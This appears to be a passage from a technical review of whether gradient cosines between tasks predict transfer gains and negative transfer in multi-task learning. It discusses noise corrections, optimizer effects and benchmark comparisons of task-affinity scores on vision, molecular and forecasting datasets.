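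(cos(g_A, g_B) + ρ√(n_A n_B)) / √((1 + n_A)(1 + n_B))

With a true cosine of −1, n = 99 for both and ρ = 0.5, this is (−1 + 49.5)/100, or about 0.49, so two opposed objectives appear to agree. A negative ρ would make aligned objectives appear to conflict.

The shared-batch dot product correctly estimates how a step for A changes B's loss on that batch. But the effect on B's loss over all the data depends on g_B, without B's error. Using independent batches for A and B gives an unbiased estimate of this effect. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) and *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) draw separate samples for this reason when they estimate dot products between objectives.

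### Whether tasks must share their data

In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue almost the opposite, that gradients show how two tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. Their tasks are to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity in a particular test, and laboratories often measure different properties on different molecules. Zhang and Cheng define the overlap between two tasks as the number of molecules with both labels divided by the number with either.

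They trained a shared network with batches of 32 molecules. Every ten steps, they computed the tasks' gradients from the same batch and took the cosine between each pair of tasks, then averaged each pair's cosines over the last fifth of training. They compared this average with the correlation between the two tasks' labels. In datasets with complete labels, the correlation between these two measures across pairs was 0.65 for 12 toxicity tests (Tox21) and 0.94 for 27 categories of drug side effect (SIDER).

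To test the role of overlap, they randomly split the molecules so that pairs of tasks shared fewer of them:

| Overlap | Correlation between gradient cosines and label correlations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

Zhang and Cheng describe a sharp transition at about 30% overlap and recommend at least 40%. They say the experiment used SIDER, but the results cover at most 66 task pairs, the number for 12 tasks, whereas SIDER has 351. Even at 20% overlap, the data don't show that the relationship has disappeared, because a correlation of 0.22 over 66 pairs is compatible with a true value of about 0.4.

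They also state a stronger proposition, that gradients carry no information about how tasks are related when the tasks share no examples. The proof sketch relies on the gradients being independent once the model's parameters are fixed. Their sampling errors are independent, but their averages still depend on the tasks. Two random, disjoint samples from one distribution each estimate the same average gradients that a shared sample would, and the half-batch correction relies on this. If the proposition were true, the disjoint halves of Wei and colleagues' data could not have agreed at 0.986.

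In the splitting experiment, the fall shown in the table may come largely from losing correlated noise. For the usual losses, one molecule's gradient is the prediction error times the gradient of the network's output. The dot product for two tasks therefore averages over all pairs of molecules, one from each task's sample. Each pair contributes the product of the two errors, multiplied by the similarity of the two output gradients. Disjoint samples remove only the pairs that match a molecule with itself. In a fully shared batch of 32, these are 32 of the 1,024 pairs, but their output gradients tend to be the most similar, and their errors tend to match when the labels do. These self-pairs could dominate the cosine late in training, when the average gradients are small.

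Zhang and Cheng compute the label correlations only from molecules with both labels, so these correlations also become less reliable as overlap falls. They attribute about half of the decline to this loss of reliability, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two causes. A random split leaves both tasks with the same kinds of molecule, so differences in chemistry can't explain the decline.

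Their data on kinases, a family of enzymes that many drugs target, are also hard to reconcile with a firm threshold. Gradient cosines correlated with label correlations at 0.67 over 210 pairs, although overlap averaged only about 20%. Zhang and Cheng attribute this result to the pairs with high overlap, since individual pairs ranged from 5% to 60%. Among six pairs from one kinase family, with about 50% overlap, the correlation was 0.92. They may be right, but six pairs are few, and the correlation among pairs with less than 30% overlap would test their explanation more directly.

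Tasks in natural datasets may also cover quite different molecules, so a low cosine could reflect the difference in inputs. This is a problem for someone studying the biology, but it matters less for predicting interference, because joint training would use the same mismatched inputs.

Zhang and Cheng's most useful result for joint training comes from Tox21, where they treat overlap as complete. For each of the 66 task pairs, they trained the two tasks separately and together, with three runs of each model. They measured the benefit of joint training as the joint model's AUC minus the average of the two single-task AUCs, where an AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. The correlation between this benefit and the gradient cosine was 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, while pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. The 66 results share only 12 single-task baselines,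 so the uncertainty is larger than for 66 independent results. The cut-offs are tiny positive numbers, as one might expect from heavily attenuated cosines, so they may not carry over to another batch size.

### Which parameters to include

The calculation should exclude output layers that belong to only one task. Task A's loss doesn't depend on task B's output layer, or B's loss on A's, so including these layers adds nothing to the dot product but lengthens both gradients. If two gradients each have length 1 on the shared parameters, with a cosine of −1, and each has length 3 on its own output layer, the cosine over all parameters is −0.1.

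Conflict also varies between shared layers, as *Recon* (2023) finds by counting conflicts in each one. In a network that sends each input through a few of many "expert" blocks, *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) finds conflict mainly in the experts that several tasks use. Noise can also differ between layers, so a layer whose cosine is close to zero may just be noisier, and each layer needs its own correction for noise.

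A cosine computed over several layers gives more weight to layers with longer gradients, and those lengths are partly arbitrary. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but makes the first layer's gradients 10 times shorter and the next layer's 10 times longer. If the two layers started with gradients of equal length and cosines of 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second, this rescaling would change the overall cosine from 0 to almost −0.5. Reporting the cosine for each layer avoids this problem. Sampling parameters evenly does little harm by comparison. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* kept every fifth gradient entry, and the resulting similarities correlated with the full ones at above 0.98.

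### From the gradient to Adam's step

Adam divides each parameter's step by the size of its past gradients, and this can make a step for one objective raise another's loss when a plain gradient step would lower it. Suppose objectives A and B have gradients g_A = (1, 1) and g_B = (2, −1). Their dot product is 1, so a plain gradient step for A lowers B's loss. If past gradients were ten times larger on the first parameter than on the second, Adam's scaling would make A's step proportional to (0.1, 1). The dot product with g_B would then be 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the step would raise B's loss.

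Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, studied this problem in networks that solve physics equations. An existing method, ConFIG, finds a direction that conflicts with none of the objectives' gradients, but Adam then changes it through scaling and momentum. At the usual momentum setting, 90% of Adam's running average comes from earlier steps. Hattler and colleagues drop the entries of Adam's step whose sign differs from ConFIG's direction and enlarge the rest. This lowered the prediction error by 19% to 28% on three equations, compared with ConFIG and unmodified Adam.

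A joint step combines the effects of several tasks, so measuring it doesn't isolate one task's effect. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that when tasks share one optimizer, momentum blurs them together at every update. A workable compromise is to freeze Adam's divisors, divide g_A by them entry by entry, and take the dot product of the result with g_B. Momentum spreads the contribution of A's current gradient over many steps, but those contributions add up to this scaled gradient as long as the divisors stay about the same.

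### When to measure

Noise can also change the apparent trend during training. *TRINITY* (2026) plots the cosines between the gradients of three losses for a model that finds highlights in videos. The cosines were negative early on and then settled near zero, which the paper interprets as negligible conflict. But if gradients shrink while the noise does not, n grows and the measured cosine approaches zero regardless of the true angle.

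The two-parameter example can show this with one addition. Suppose the model has many other parameters that don't affect either average loss but whose gradients vary randomly from batch to batch, with a total noise variance of 99 for each objective. With independent batches, the measured cosines along the joint training path would be roughly:

| Position | True cosine | n | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
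| (0, 4) | 0.88 | 5.8 | 0.13 |
| (0, 2) | 0.60 | 19.8 | 0.03 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 49.5 | 0 |
| (0, ½) | −0.60 | 79.2 | −0.007 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 99 | −0.01 |

The measured cosine seems to settle near zero while the true one falls to −1.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* predicts this growth in n as gradients shrink. The noise itself may also grow, as *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2020) found on common benchmarks. Wei and colleagues saw the noise scale rise sharply once their pendulum scores levelled off, so they took their pendulum measurements from runs that were still improving.

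Measuring early avoids some of this noise. *Exploring Task Affinities through NTK Alignment and Early Training Dynamics* (Morello, Grégoire and Verboven, 2024) proposes taking gradient-based measures in the first stages of training and averaging them over several runs. It relates these measures through the neural tangent kernel, a table of how similar the network's output gradients are for each pair of inputs. The same similarity appeared in the molecule-by-molecule dot product. The kernel depends on the random initial weights, which is one reason to average over runs. Morello and colleagues found that the early averages were robust estimates of task affinity, but they tested this on synthetic data.

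Even a precise measurement early in training can miss later changes. The correlation between Zhang and Cheng's cosines and their final values was 0.63 after one epoch (one pass through the data), 0.73 after 20 and 0.89 after 50. They say the cosines stabilise by epoch 20, but about half of the variation in the final values was still unexplained at that point. Separate values at several checkpoints would also reveal a change of sign that an average over training can hide, as averaging did with TAG's scores in the two-parameter example.

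### What to state with a gradient measurement

Someone reading a gradient cosine needs the following to interpret it:

- the number of examples behind each gradient, where they came from, and whether the two objectives used the same ones
- the cosine between independent batches of the same objective, or another estimate of n
- the dot product and both corrected norms as well as the cosine, with the variation between batches separate from the variation between training runs
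- the parameters included, preferably with a value for each layer
- the optimizer and loss weights, and whether the vectors are raw gradients, scaled gradients or actual steps
- the checkpoints measured, the losses at those points, and any averaging over time

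## How well the measures predict final gains and losses

Even a precise gradient measurement may predict a model's final performance poorly. Checking this requires training the models, measuring the transfer gains and comparing them with the scores. A score might predict the size of each gain, rank a target task's possible partners, or just identify the best partner, each easier than the one before. Suppose three partners change a target's performance by +20%, +5% and −10%. Scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 rank them correctly, while scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 identify only the best one. Neither set shows that the third partner does harm, because that also requires knowing which score corresponds to zero gain.

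### Six scores on five vision tasks

Azorin, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Match!" A Benchmark of Task Affinity Scores for Joint Learning*, tested six scores in all three ways. They used the same five indoor-scene tasks as Standley and colleagues. They trained one network for each task and a joint network for each of the ten pairs, which gave 20 gains to predict, two per pair. Each single-task network had half the capacity of a joint network, which favours joint training in the comparison. They calculated each gain as the fall in loss from single-task to joint training, divided by the joint network's loss. The largest gain was 78%, for edges trained with normals, which means the joint network's loss on edges was 44% lower than the single-task network's.

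Two of the scores were the gradient cosine and lookahead affinity, both averaged over training. Azorin and colleagues computed them during the very joint runs whose results the scores had to predict. This would be pointless in practice, because the finished run already gives the answer, but it gave the two scores favourable conditions. The other four scores need no joint training:

- taxonomy distance: how far apart two tasks are in a tree taken from the Taskonomy project
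- input attribution: whether two single-task networks rely on the same parts of an image
- representation similarity: whether two single-task networks treat the same images as alike
- label injection: how much a single-task network's test loss falls if its input also includes the correct label for the other task

Azorin and colleagues proposed label injection themselves. If the target task is to recognise a handwritten digit, for example, knowing whether it is odd or even rules out half of the answers.

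The table shows how well the scores predicted final gains and losses. The last column is the average difference, in percentage points, between the gain from the best partner and the gain from the highest-scoring partner.

| Score | Correlation with gain, all pairs | Average rank correlation | Best partner found | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | −0.08 | 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 31.2 |
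| Lookahead affinity | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0 of 5 | 31.2 |
| Taxonomy distance | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 | 24.0 |
| Input attribution | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1 of 5 | 23.3 |
| Representation similarity | −0.15 | 0.20 | 1 of 5 | 31.2 |
| Label injection | 0.47 | 0.47 | 4 of 5 | 1.7 |

Neither gradient score predicted the size of the gains. Depth and normals had by far the highest cosine, 0.084, but both did slightly worse when trained together than alone. Leaving this pair out raises the cosine's correlation with gain only to 0.12. The cosine also gives each pair a single value, so it can't reflect differences such as normals improving edges by 78% while edges improved normals by only 2%.

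Some correlations for individual targets are much higher. Lookahead affinity had a correlation of 0.97 with the gains for depth and 0.76 with those for segmentation, but −0.66 with those for edges. Each correlation is calculated from only four partners, so it has to exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant. The correlation for depth passes that threshold, but depth lost about half a percent with two of the partners and 8% to 10% with the other two, so the score could correlate highly mainly by separating those two pairs.

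The gradient scores do better when judged by rank correlation. Each target has four partners, which form six pairs to put in order, or 30 pairs over all five targets. The cosine ordered 21 of the 30 correctly, lookahead affinity 19 and label injection 22, so the three measures differ by at most three pairs. Guessing would get about 15 right.

The gradient scores got most of the order right, but this didn't help much in choosing a partner because their mistakes came where a wrong choice did the most harm. For edges, both scores were highest for keypoints. Training edges with keypoints made the result 8.7% worse than training alone, and 86.7 percentage points worse than training with normals. Choosing partners at random would have given an average shortfall of 27.2 points, slightly smaller than with either gradient score.

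Label injection did best on all three tests, but much of its success came from one partner, normals. Normals was the best partner for each of the other four tasks, so always adding normals would have done just as well for those four. Without the pairs with normals as the partner, label injection's correlation with gain falls from 0.47 to 0.33. With 16 pairs left, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

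A label that helps as an input doesn't always help as a training task. Giving the depth network the correct normals produced a label-injection score of 66%, but learning to predict normals alongside depth made depth 0.5% worse. By Azorin and colleagues' compute formulas, label injection also takes as much training as the full transfer matrix with its baselines, so anyone with enough compute to use it could measure the gains directly.

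### Other direct comparisons

*Enabling Asymmetric Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Task Learning with Self-Auxiliaries* (Graffeuille, Koh and colleagues, 2024) also found that gradient scores ranked partner tasks poorly. For nine attributes from the CelebA photographs, the average rank correlation with measured gains was −0.05 for the angle between gradients and −0.06 for lookahead affinity. Computing lookahead affinity on validation data instead of training data made no difference.

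On two datasets of street and indoor scenes, both gradient scores had a rank correlation of −0.33 with the final gains and losses. Each dataset has only three tasks, so every target has two possible partners, and a score either orders them correctly or reverses them. A correlation of −0.33 means the order was right for one target and wrong for two. Feature similarity, which tests how well features learned for one task work for another, had a correlation of 1 on both datasets but −0.07 on CelebA. The best result on CelebA was 0.26, from loss weights that the training procedure adjusted to reduce validation loss.

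Graffeuille and colleagues also noticed that gains depended more on the target task than on its partner. A method could therefore score well on a correlation computed over all targets at once by predicting which tasks generally benefit from joint training, even if it couldn't rank the partners of any one task.

The main counterexample comes from Zhang and Cheng, who found a correlation of 0.71 between gradient cosine and joint-training benefit for toxicity tests. Their measure of benefit averages over the two tasks in a pair, which suits a symmetric score like the cosine. All their tasks also have the same form and use the same molecules, whereas the five vision tasks have very different outputs and losses.

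*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) instead fixes two objectives, interpreting images and generating them, and compares 63 configurations for training models on both. None of the conflict measures based on gradient direction predicted which configurations achieved the best trade-off. The joint loss at the end of training tracked the trade-off closely, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (a lower loss went with a better result).

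This shows that the trade-off was predictable in principle, but the final loss is available only after the training run. With the loss a quarter of the way through as the forecast, the rank correlation weakened to −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.62 to −0.17). An early loss is therefore some guide to the outcome, but it requires a quarter of a run for every configuration and leaves most of the ranking uncertain.

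### Fitting scores to measured gains

A raw score may not be on the same scale as the gain it should predict, so Ayman and colleagues train a small number of task groups, measure the gains and use them to calibrate the scores. Their method, ETAP, does this in two stages, starting from the gradient scores described earlier.

In the first stage, ETAP averages the other group members' scores onto each target task and fits a smooth curve, built from joined polynomial pieces, that converts this average into a predicted gain. The second stage fits a linear regression to the remaining errors, with one input per task recording whether that task is in the group. For example, if predictions are consistently too high when a certain task is present, this stage lowers them. The final prediction is the sum of the two stages' outputs.

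Ayman and colleagues tested ETAP on nine CelebA attributes, seven forecasting tasks for an electricity transformer (ETTm1), ten tasks predicting whether peptides bind to particular molecules (Chemical), and ten bus routes (Ridership). The table shows correlations with measured gains, first for pairs of tasks without fitting and then for groups.

| Dataset | TAG, pairs | Grad-TAG, pairs | ETAP's raw score, pairs | TAG, groups | ETAP fitted to 10 groups |
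|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| ETTm1 | 0.43 | −0.27 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Chemical | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ridership | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

The raw gradient scores had some predictive value, but their correlations with the gains of task pairs were all below 0.5. Grad-TAG's weak results are consistent with the small errors that Li, Sharma and Zhang reported for it, because those errors were in predicting absolute performance, which depends heavily on each task's difficulty.

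The contribution of each fitting stage varied by dataset. On ETTm1, a straight line from scores to gains had a correlation of 0.45, while the curve had 0.84. The second stage had a negligible effect there, so nearly all the improvement came from the shape of the curve. On CelebA, the curve was no better than a straight line, but the second stage raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.45. On Chemical, the second stage raised it from 0.36 to 0.50.

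ETAP's second stage uses information about group membership, so its final correlations don't isolate what gradients contribute. Comparing ETAP with Li, Nguyen and Zhang's regression, which uses only group membership, gives a better indication. Ayman and colleagues fitted both methods to the same 21 to 37 trained groups, depending on the dataset. ETAP's correlation was higher by 0.05 on Chemical, 0.08 on CelebA, 0.10 on Ridership and 0.29 on ETTm1. Gradient scores seem to add useful information, although on three of the four datasets the regression could predict most of what ETAP could.

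The ETTm1 result may depend on the choice of training groups. ETAP's correlation on ETTm1 was 0.64 in this comparison, where it was fitted to 21 groups, but 0.84 in the main test, where it was fitted to only ten.

### What a correlation is worth in a decision

If the scores and gains for one target's partners follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, picking the partner with the highest score gives, on average, a fraction r of the best partner's advantage over a random one. For example, if a random partner gives no gain and the best gives 10%, a score with a correlation of 0.4 leads to an average gain of about 4%. A modest correlation can be useful if measuring the scores takes much less compute than training every pair. The vision benchmark shows how far a real case can depart from this average when one partner is far better than the rest.

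The groupings chosen with ETAP are a more direct test. Ayman and colleagues fitted it to ten groups, used its predictions to divide the tasks among a limited number of networks and measured the total loss, or total error for CelebA. These are the results for three groups:

| Dataset | All tasks together | TAG | ETAP | Best grouping found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 50.02 | 50.22 | 49.61 | 48.63 |
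| ETTm1 | 4.20 | 3.96 | 3.93 | 3.83 |
| Chemical | 4.83 | 4.80 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Ridership | 18.95 | 18.31 | 17.83 | 16.90 |

ETAP captured 73% of the possible improvement over joint training on ETTm1, 55% on Ridership and 29% on each of the other two datasets. The total losses of its groupings were near-optimal, as Ayman and colleagues say, but the improvements over joint training were not. On Chemical with four groups, ETAP's loss was 4.83, the same as that of one network trained on all the tasks, while the best grouping found had a loss of 4.67.

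The reference groupings come from an exhaustive search on CelebA and ETTm1 and a search over half of all task combinations on the other two datasets. These searches favour groups whose training runs happened to go well, so the best figures are probably slightly too good and the true gaps somewhat smaller.

The method with the higher correlation also didn't always choose better groups. TAG's correlation with group gains was only 0.10 on CelebA and 0.15 on Ridership, yet when the tasks were split into two groups, it found better groupings than ETAP on both datasets. On CelebA, its total error was 49.67, compared with 49.92 for ETAP. A search uses only the groups with the highest predictions, so being right about most groups is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good choice.

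Results for the same method can vary between experiments by as much as some of these methods differ from each other. In Ayman and colleagues' test, TAG's total error with three groups on CelebA was 50.22, worse than training all nine attributes together. Fifty and colleagues had reported 49.52 for TAG with the same attributes and number of groups. That difference of 0.70 is larger than ETAP's 0.61 advantage over TAG in the table.

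### Predicting whether joint training will do harm

The sign of the transfer gain matters more than its size when deciding whether to train two tasks together. The correlation between predicted and actual gains is a poor guide to whether a measure gets the sign right, because adding a constant to every prediction can turn predicted harm into predicted benefit without changing the correlation.

Even with the right zero point, a score that correlates only moderately with the gains will often get their sign wrong. If scores and gains are jointly normal and half of all partners help, the sign is right with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That is 63% for a correlation of 0.4 and 82% for 0.84. The same formula gave the expected sign agreement between two gradients.

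The natural way to read a gradient score is to predict a gain when it is positive and harm when it is negative. Azorin and colleagues' raw scores show that this can work badly. All ten of their average cosines were positive, between 0.004 and 0.084, but 12 of the 20 gains were negative, so the sign of the cosine was right in 8 cases. The sign of lookahead affinity was right in 11 and that of label injection in 14, compared with 12 for predicting harm every time.

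Lookahead affinity was negative in only three cases. All three were real cases of harm, but it missed the other nine cases of harm. The cosine may have failed partly because Azorin and colleagues computed both tasks' gradients on the same batch, and shared noise can hide a conflict. Measuring the gradients better still wouldn't fix the zero point, which shifts with the size of the single-task network.

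The amount of data also affects the outcome. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, the joint model predicted hardness less accurately with more resistivity data. Its R² for hardness, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average, fell from 0.87 with 5,000 resistivity samples to 0.76 with 25,000. The average cosine of about zero that the paper reports for these two tasks can't account for both results.

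A cosine threshold fitted to measured gains can work better than a threshold of zero. Zhang and Cheng report that training only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.10 would avoid 77% of the cases of negative transfer and keep 85% of the beneficial pairs. That accuracy is useful if it holds for new tasks, but they don't describe testing the threshold on separate pairs, and a threshold chosen and tested on the same pairs will look better than it is.

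Methods that train on many groups of tasks have the strongest results for predicting whether the final effect is a gain or a loss. Li, Nguyen and Zhang achieved F1 scores of about 0.8, roughly four times those of methods that measure source tasks one at a time or average such measurements.

Ayman and colleagues compared the same regression with ETAP on their four datasets:

| Dataset | Groups trained | F1, regression on membership | F1, ETAP | ETAP's correlation with gain |
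|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 32 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| ETTm1 | 21 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Chemical | 37 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Ridership | 35 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

ETAP had similar correlations on ETTm1 and Chemical, but its F1 scores were 0.31 and 0.94. Much of this difference may come from how common helpful and harmful groups were in each dataset. Li, Nguyen and Zhang's F1 counts the rarer outcome, but Ayman and colleagues don't specify whether theirs counts helpful or harmful groups. If 90% of groups helped and F1 counted the helpful ones, predicting "helps" every time would score 0.95. The 0.94 on Chemical is therefore hard to interpret without the share of groups that did harm. The 0.31 on ETTm1 shows more clearly that a method can predict much of the variation in gains and still be unreliable about which groups do harm.

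## Why conflicting gradients and negative transfer often come apart

The gradient scores may have predicted final results poorly because the measurements were noisy, but it is also possible that gradient conflict is not the main cause of negative transfer. Much of the literature assumes that it is. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) notes that most work on multi-task optimization treats conflicting gradients as a main cause of negative transfer, and *CRLoMTL* (2026) holds that they can slow convergence, destabilise training and degrade performance. The reasoning from conflict to harm has three premises:

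1. When two objectives' gradients conflict, a step for one raises the other's loss.
2. Over a whole run, such steps leave an objective with a higher training loss than it would have reached alone.
3. A higher training loss means worse performance on new data.

The claim about single steps is true for small steps, although a joint step can still lower both losses. The other two claims are much less certain.

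### From single steps to the end of training

Two tasks can conflict at every step and still both finish with a loss of zero. Suppose a model predicts ax₁ + bx₂ from an input (x₁, x₂), where a and b are shared parameters. Task A has one training example, with input (2, 1), and task B has one with input (−2, 1). The correct answer is 1 for both, so the losses are

L_A = ½(2a + b − 1)²

L_B = ½(−2a + b − 1)²

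At (0, 0) the gradients are (−2, −1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of −0.6. A small step for A alone raises B's loss. In a joint step, the gradient components in a cancel and b increases. The cosine stays at −0.6 until the parameters reach (0, 1), where both losses are zero. In the earlier two-parameter example, the cosine began at 0.88, but the final result was worse for both objectives. The final losses depend on whether some setting of the parameters suits both tasks, and the angle between the gradients at one point doesn't show whether such a setting exists.

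Large networks often have parameter values that minimize every task's training loss at once. When Kurin and colleagues trained a network on the 40 CelebA attributes without regularization (techniques that limit overfitting), minimizing the plain sum of the losses quickly drove each task's training loss towards its lowest possible value.

Conflicts are nevertheless common on this dataset. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained networks of several sizes on the same attributes and counted the task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine in each epoch. Conflicts became more frequent towards the end of training, while the loss kept falling, and the increase didn't harm the final models. Noise may explain part of the increase, because when unrelated errors in two gradients are much larger than the true gradients,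 about half of the measured cosines are negative. Runs with very high counts tended to produce poor models, but among runs with fewer conflicts, the count was only weakly related to performance.

The share of conflicting gradients also changed little with model size, even though Royer and colleagues found that larger models generally gained more from joint training. On indoor scenes from Taskonomy, changing the learning rate produced about 27 times as much variance in this share as changing the network's width, though that ratio depends on how widely they varied each setting. The share was more useful for comparing tasks. In DomainNet, a set of images in six styles, quick sketches differed from the other styles both in their conflicts and in their joint-training results.

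When Mueller and colleagues found higher training loss after joint training, it was typically at least ten times the loss of single-task runs. But these losses can be tiny, about 0.0001 in one experiment, so a large ratio may be a very small absolute difference. Whether that difference matters depends on how training loss relates to performance on new data.

### From training loss to new data

Conflicting gradients can be useful, as in weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to pull them towards zero. Training stops where the gradients of the task loss and the penalty cancel, so their cosine at that point is exactly −1 unless both are zero. The penalty also raises the final training loss, but it often improves performance on new data by reducing overfitting.

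Another task can have the same effect. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the best value for new data on the target task is 1. The target's training examples are noisy, so its training loss is lowest at a slightly different value. An auxiliary task's loss is lowest at 0.8. Each loss is half the squared distance between θ and the value that minimises that loss, and joint training weights the two losses equally.

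| Target examples | Value they favour | θ after joint training | Training loss, alone | Training loss, joint | New-data loss, alone | New-data loss, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Many | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.0072 | 0.0008 | 0.0032 |

In both rows, the gradients have a cosine of −1 at the end of training, and joint training raises the target's training loss. The auxiliary task helps when there are few examples because it corrects a large sampling error, but when there are many, that error is small and the pull towards 0.8 adds more error than it removes.

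Jiang and colleagues looked for this effect in a network trained on DomainNet. The target task was to recognise either paintings or quick sketches, and the auxiliary task mixed all the other styles. They took single joint steps from the same partly trained model, each with a different auxiliary weight, and measured the change on validation data. The gradient cosine was not strongly related to this change, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. Replacing the auxiliary task with weight decay gave a similar pattern. The experiment shows that conflict is a poor guide to how a single step affects performance on unseen data, but it doesn't test the effect of a whole training run.

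Mueller and colleagues followed whole training runs. In one experiment, they divided a set of small clothing images into halves of 25,000 and made the first half the target task. Training on both halves together improved test accuracy on the target task when the second half had its correct labels, and lowered it when they shuffled those labels. To find out whether poorer optimization explained the harm, they compared models at the same training loss. The differences in accuracy remained, and they appeared while the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. Tasks with large gains or losses in four other datasets showed the same pattern.

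The harm therefore did not come from joint training stopping at too high a loss. Conflict could still matter in another way, by steering the network early on towards a solution that generalizes worse, which is how Mueller and colleagues interpret their results. They looked for signs of this in three quantities that earlier work had linked to poor generalization in single-task training:

- sharpness, or how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly
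- Fisher information early in training, which reflects how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights
- the variation in gradients between training examples

None of them separated the tasks that gained from those that lost. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs divided here into 20 classification tasks, seven tasks changed significantly under joint training. All seven ended with sharper solutions, but three gained between 3.5 and 3.9 percentage points of accuracy and four lost between 2.9 and 8.8.

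They then varied the amount of conflict directly. For each of three target tasks from CIFAR-100, they chose random partners to make sets of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks, and measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the joint gradient. Lower cosines went with worse values of all three quantities but correlated very little with test accuracy. Accuracy on one target, recognising kinds of fish, was highest with the partners that gave the lowest cosine.

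This cosine depends partly on the number of tasks, because the joint gradient includes the target task's own gradient. If k gradients have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, each has a cosine of 1/√k with their sum, which is 0.71 for 2 tasks and 0.22 for 20. A low cosine may therefore mean that the network had more tasks and data to learn from, even if no two gradients were opposed. For fish, the benefit of the extra data may have outweighed the harm from conflict. The experiment is good evidence that a low cosine with the joint gradient needn't hurt accuracy, but it doesn't separate the effect of conflict from the effects of adding tasks and data.

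### How the data can cause harm

Jiang and colleagues argue that distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the target task's test data, explains negative transfer better than gradient conflict does. Raising the auxiliary task's weight moves the training mixture away from the target task's training data, which can bring the mixture closer to the test data or further from it. They measured the mismatch as 1 minus the trained model's average confidence in its top answer on test images.

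For paintings, the mismatch fell and then rose as the auxiliary weight increased, and the transfer gain went from positive to negative. For quick sketches, the mismatch only rose, and the gain was always negative. Mismatch tracked the gains much better than the cosine had. But models that perform badly on test images also tend to be less confident about them, so the measure is close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. Computing the mismatch also requires a trained model for each weight.

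In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré isolate the effect of the inputs with a simpler model in which each task's labels are a linear function of its inputs. All the tasks share a layer with r outputs, and each has its own output weights. If r is at least the number of tasks, there is a best joint solution that gives every task its single-task solution, so nothing transfers in either direction. They therefore study two tasks with r = 1, where both must use the same direction in weight space and can only rescale it.

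In their simulation, the target and two alternative source tasks follow nearly the same rule, with a cosine of 0.96 between the target's true weights and each source's. The two sources have identical rules and differ only in their inputs. The source whose inputs vary most along the same directions as the target's helped the target. The source whose inputs vary most along different directions harmed the target when that source had few examples, but helped once it had many. A source provides precise information about the directions in which its inputs vary strongly, so it needs far more examples to be useful along the others.

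Wu and colleagues also prove a general result. Let c be κ sin α, where α is the angle between the two tasks' true weights and κ is the condition number of the target's inputs, roughly the ratio of their variation along the widest direction to that along the narrowest. If c is at most ⅓ and the source has enough examples, then with high probability the relative error in the target's weights is at most

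6c + (1/(1 − 3c)) × (size of the target's label noise / size of its signal)

In the simulation, κ is around 100 and sin α is 0.28, so c is about 28. The theorem's condition therefore holds only for tasks much more alike than these, and even then the bound is not very informative unless c is well below ⅙.

The simulation also shows that a gradient cosine doesn't account for how many examples a source has. In linear regression, a task's average gradient is the covariance of its inputs multiplied by the error in the current weights, so the cosine reflects differences between the tasks' inputs. But adding examples from the same source doesn't change the expected direction of its gradient. At a given point in training, the expected cosine therefore stays the same as the source grows, even if the source is harmful when small and helpful when large.

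### Harm with cosines near zero

Joint training seems able to hurt performance even when gradients show no conflict on average, so conflict may not cause most negative transfer. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang trained networks to predict electrical resistivity from 52,388 samples, hardness from 800, and whether an alloy can form a glass-like structure from 840. Joint training lowered R² from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness, averaged over five runs. The average gradient cosine for each pair of tasks was within 0.002 of zero.

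As described earlier, the joint model predicted hardness less accurately with more resistivity data, and its R² fell to 0.67 with all 52,388 resistivity samples. Kang concludes that the data imbalance was the main cause.

The paper also attributes the harm to gradients "misaligned by 66–75°". Kang calculated those angles from the slopes of two simplified formulas, one for resistivity and one for hardness, not from the network. Angles in that range would also mean cosines of about 0.4 to 0.25, so the gradients would partly agree.

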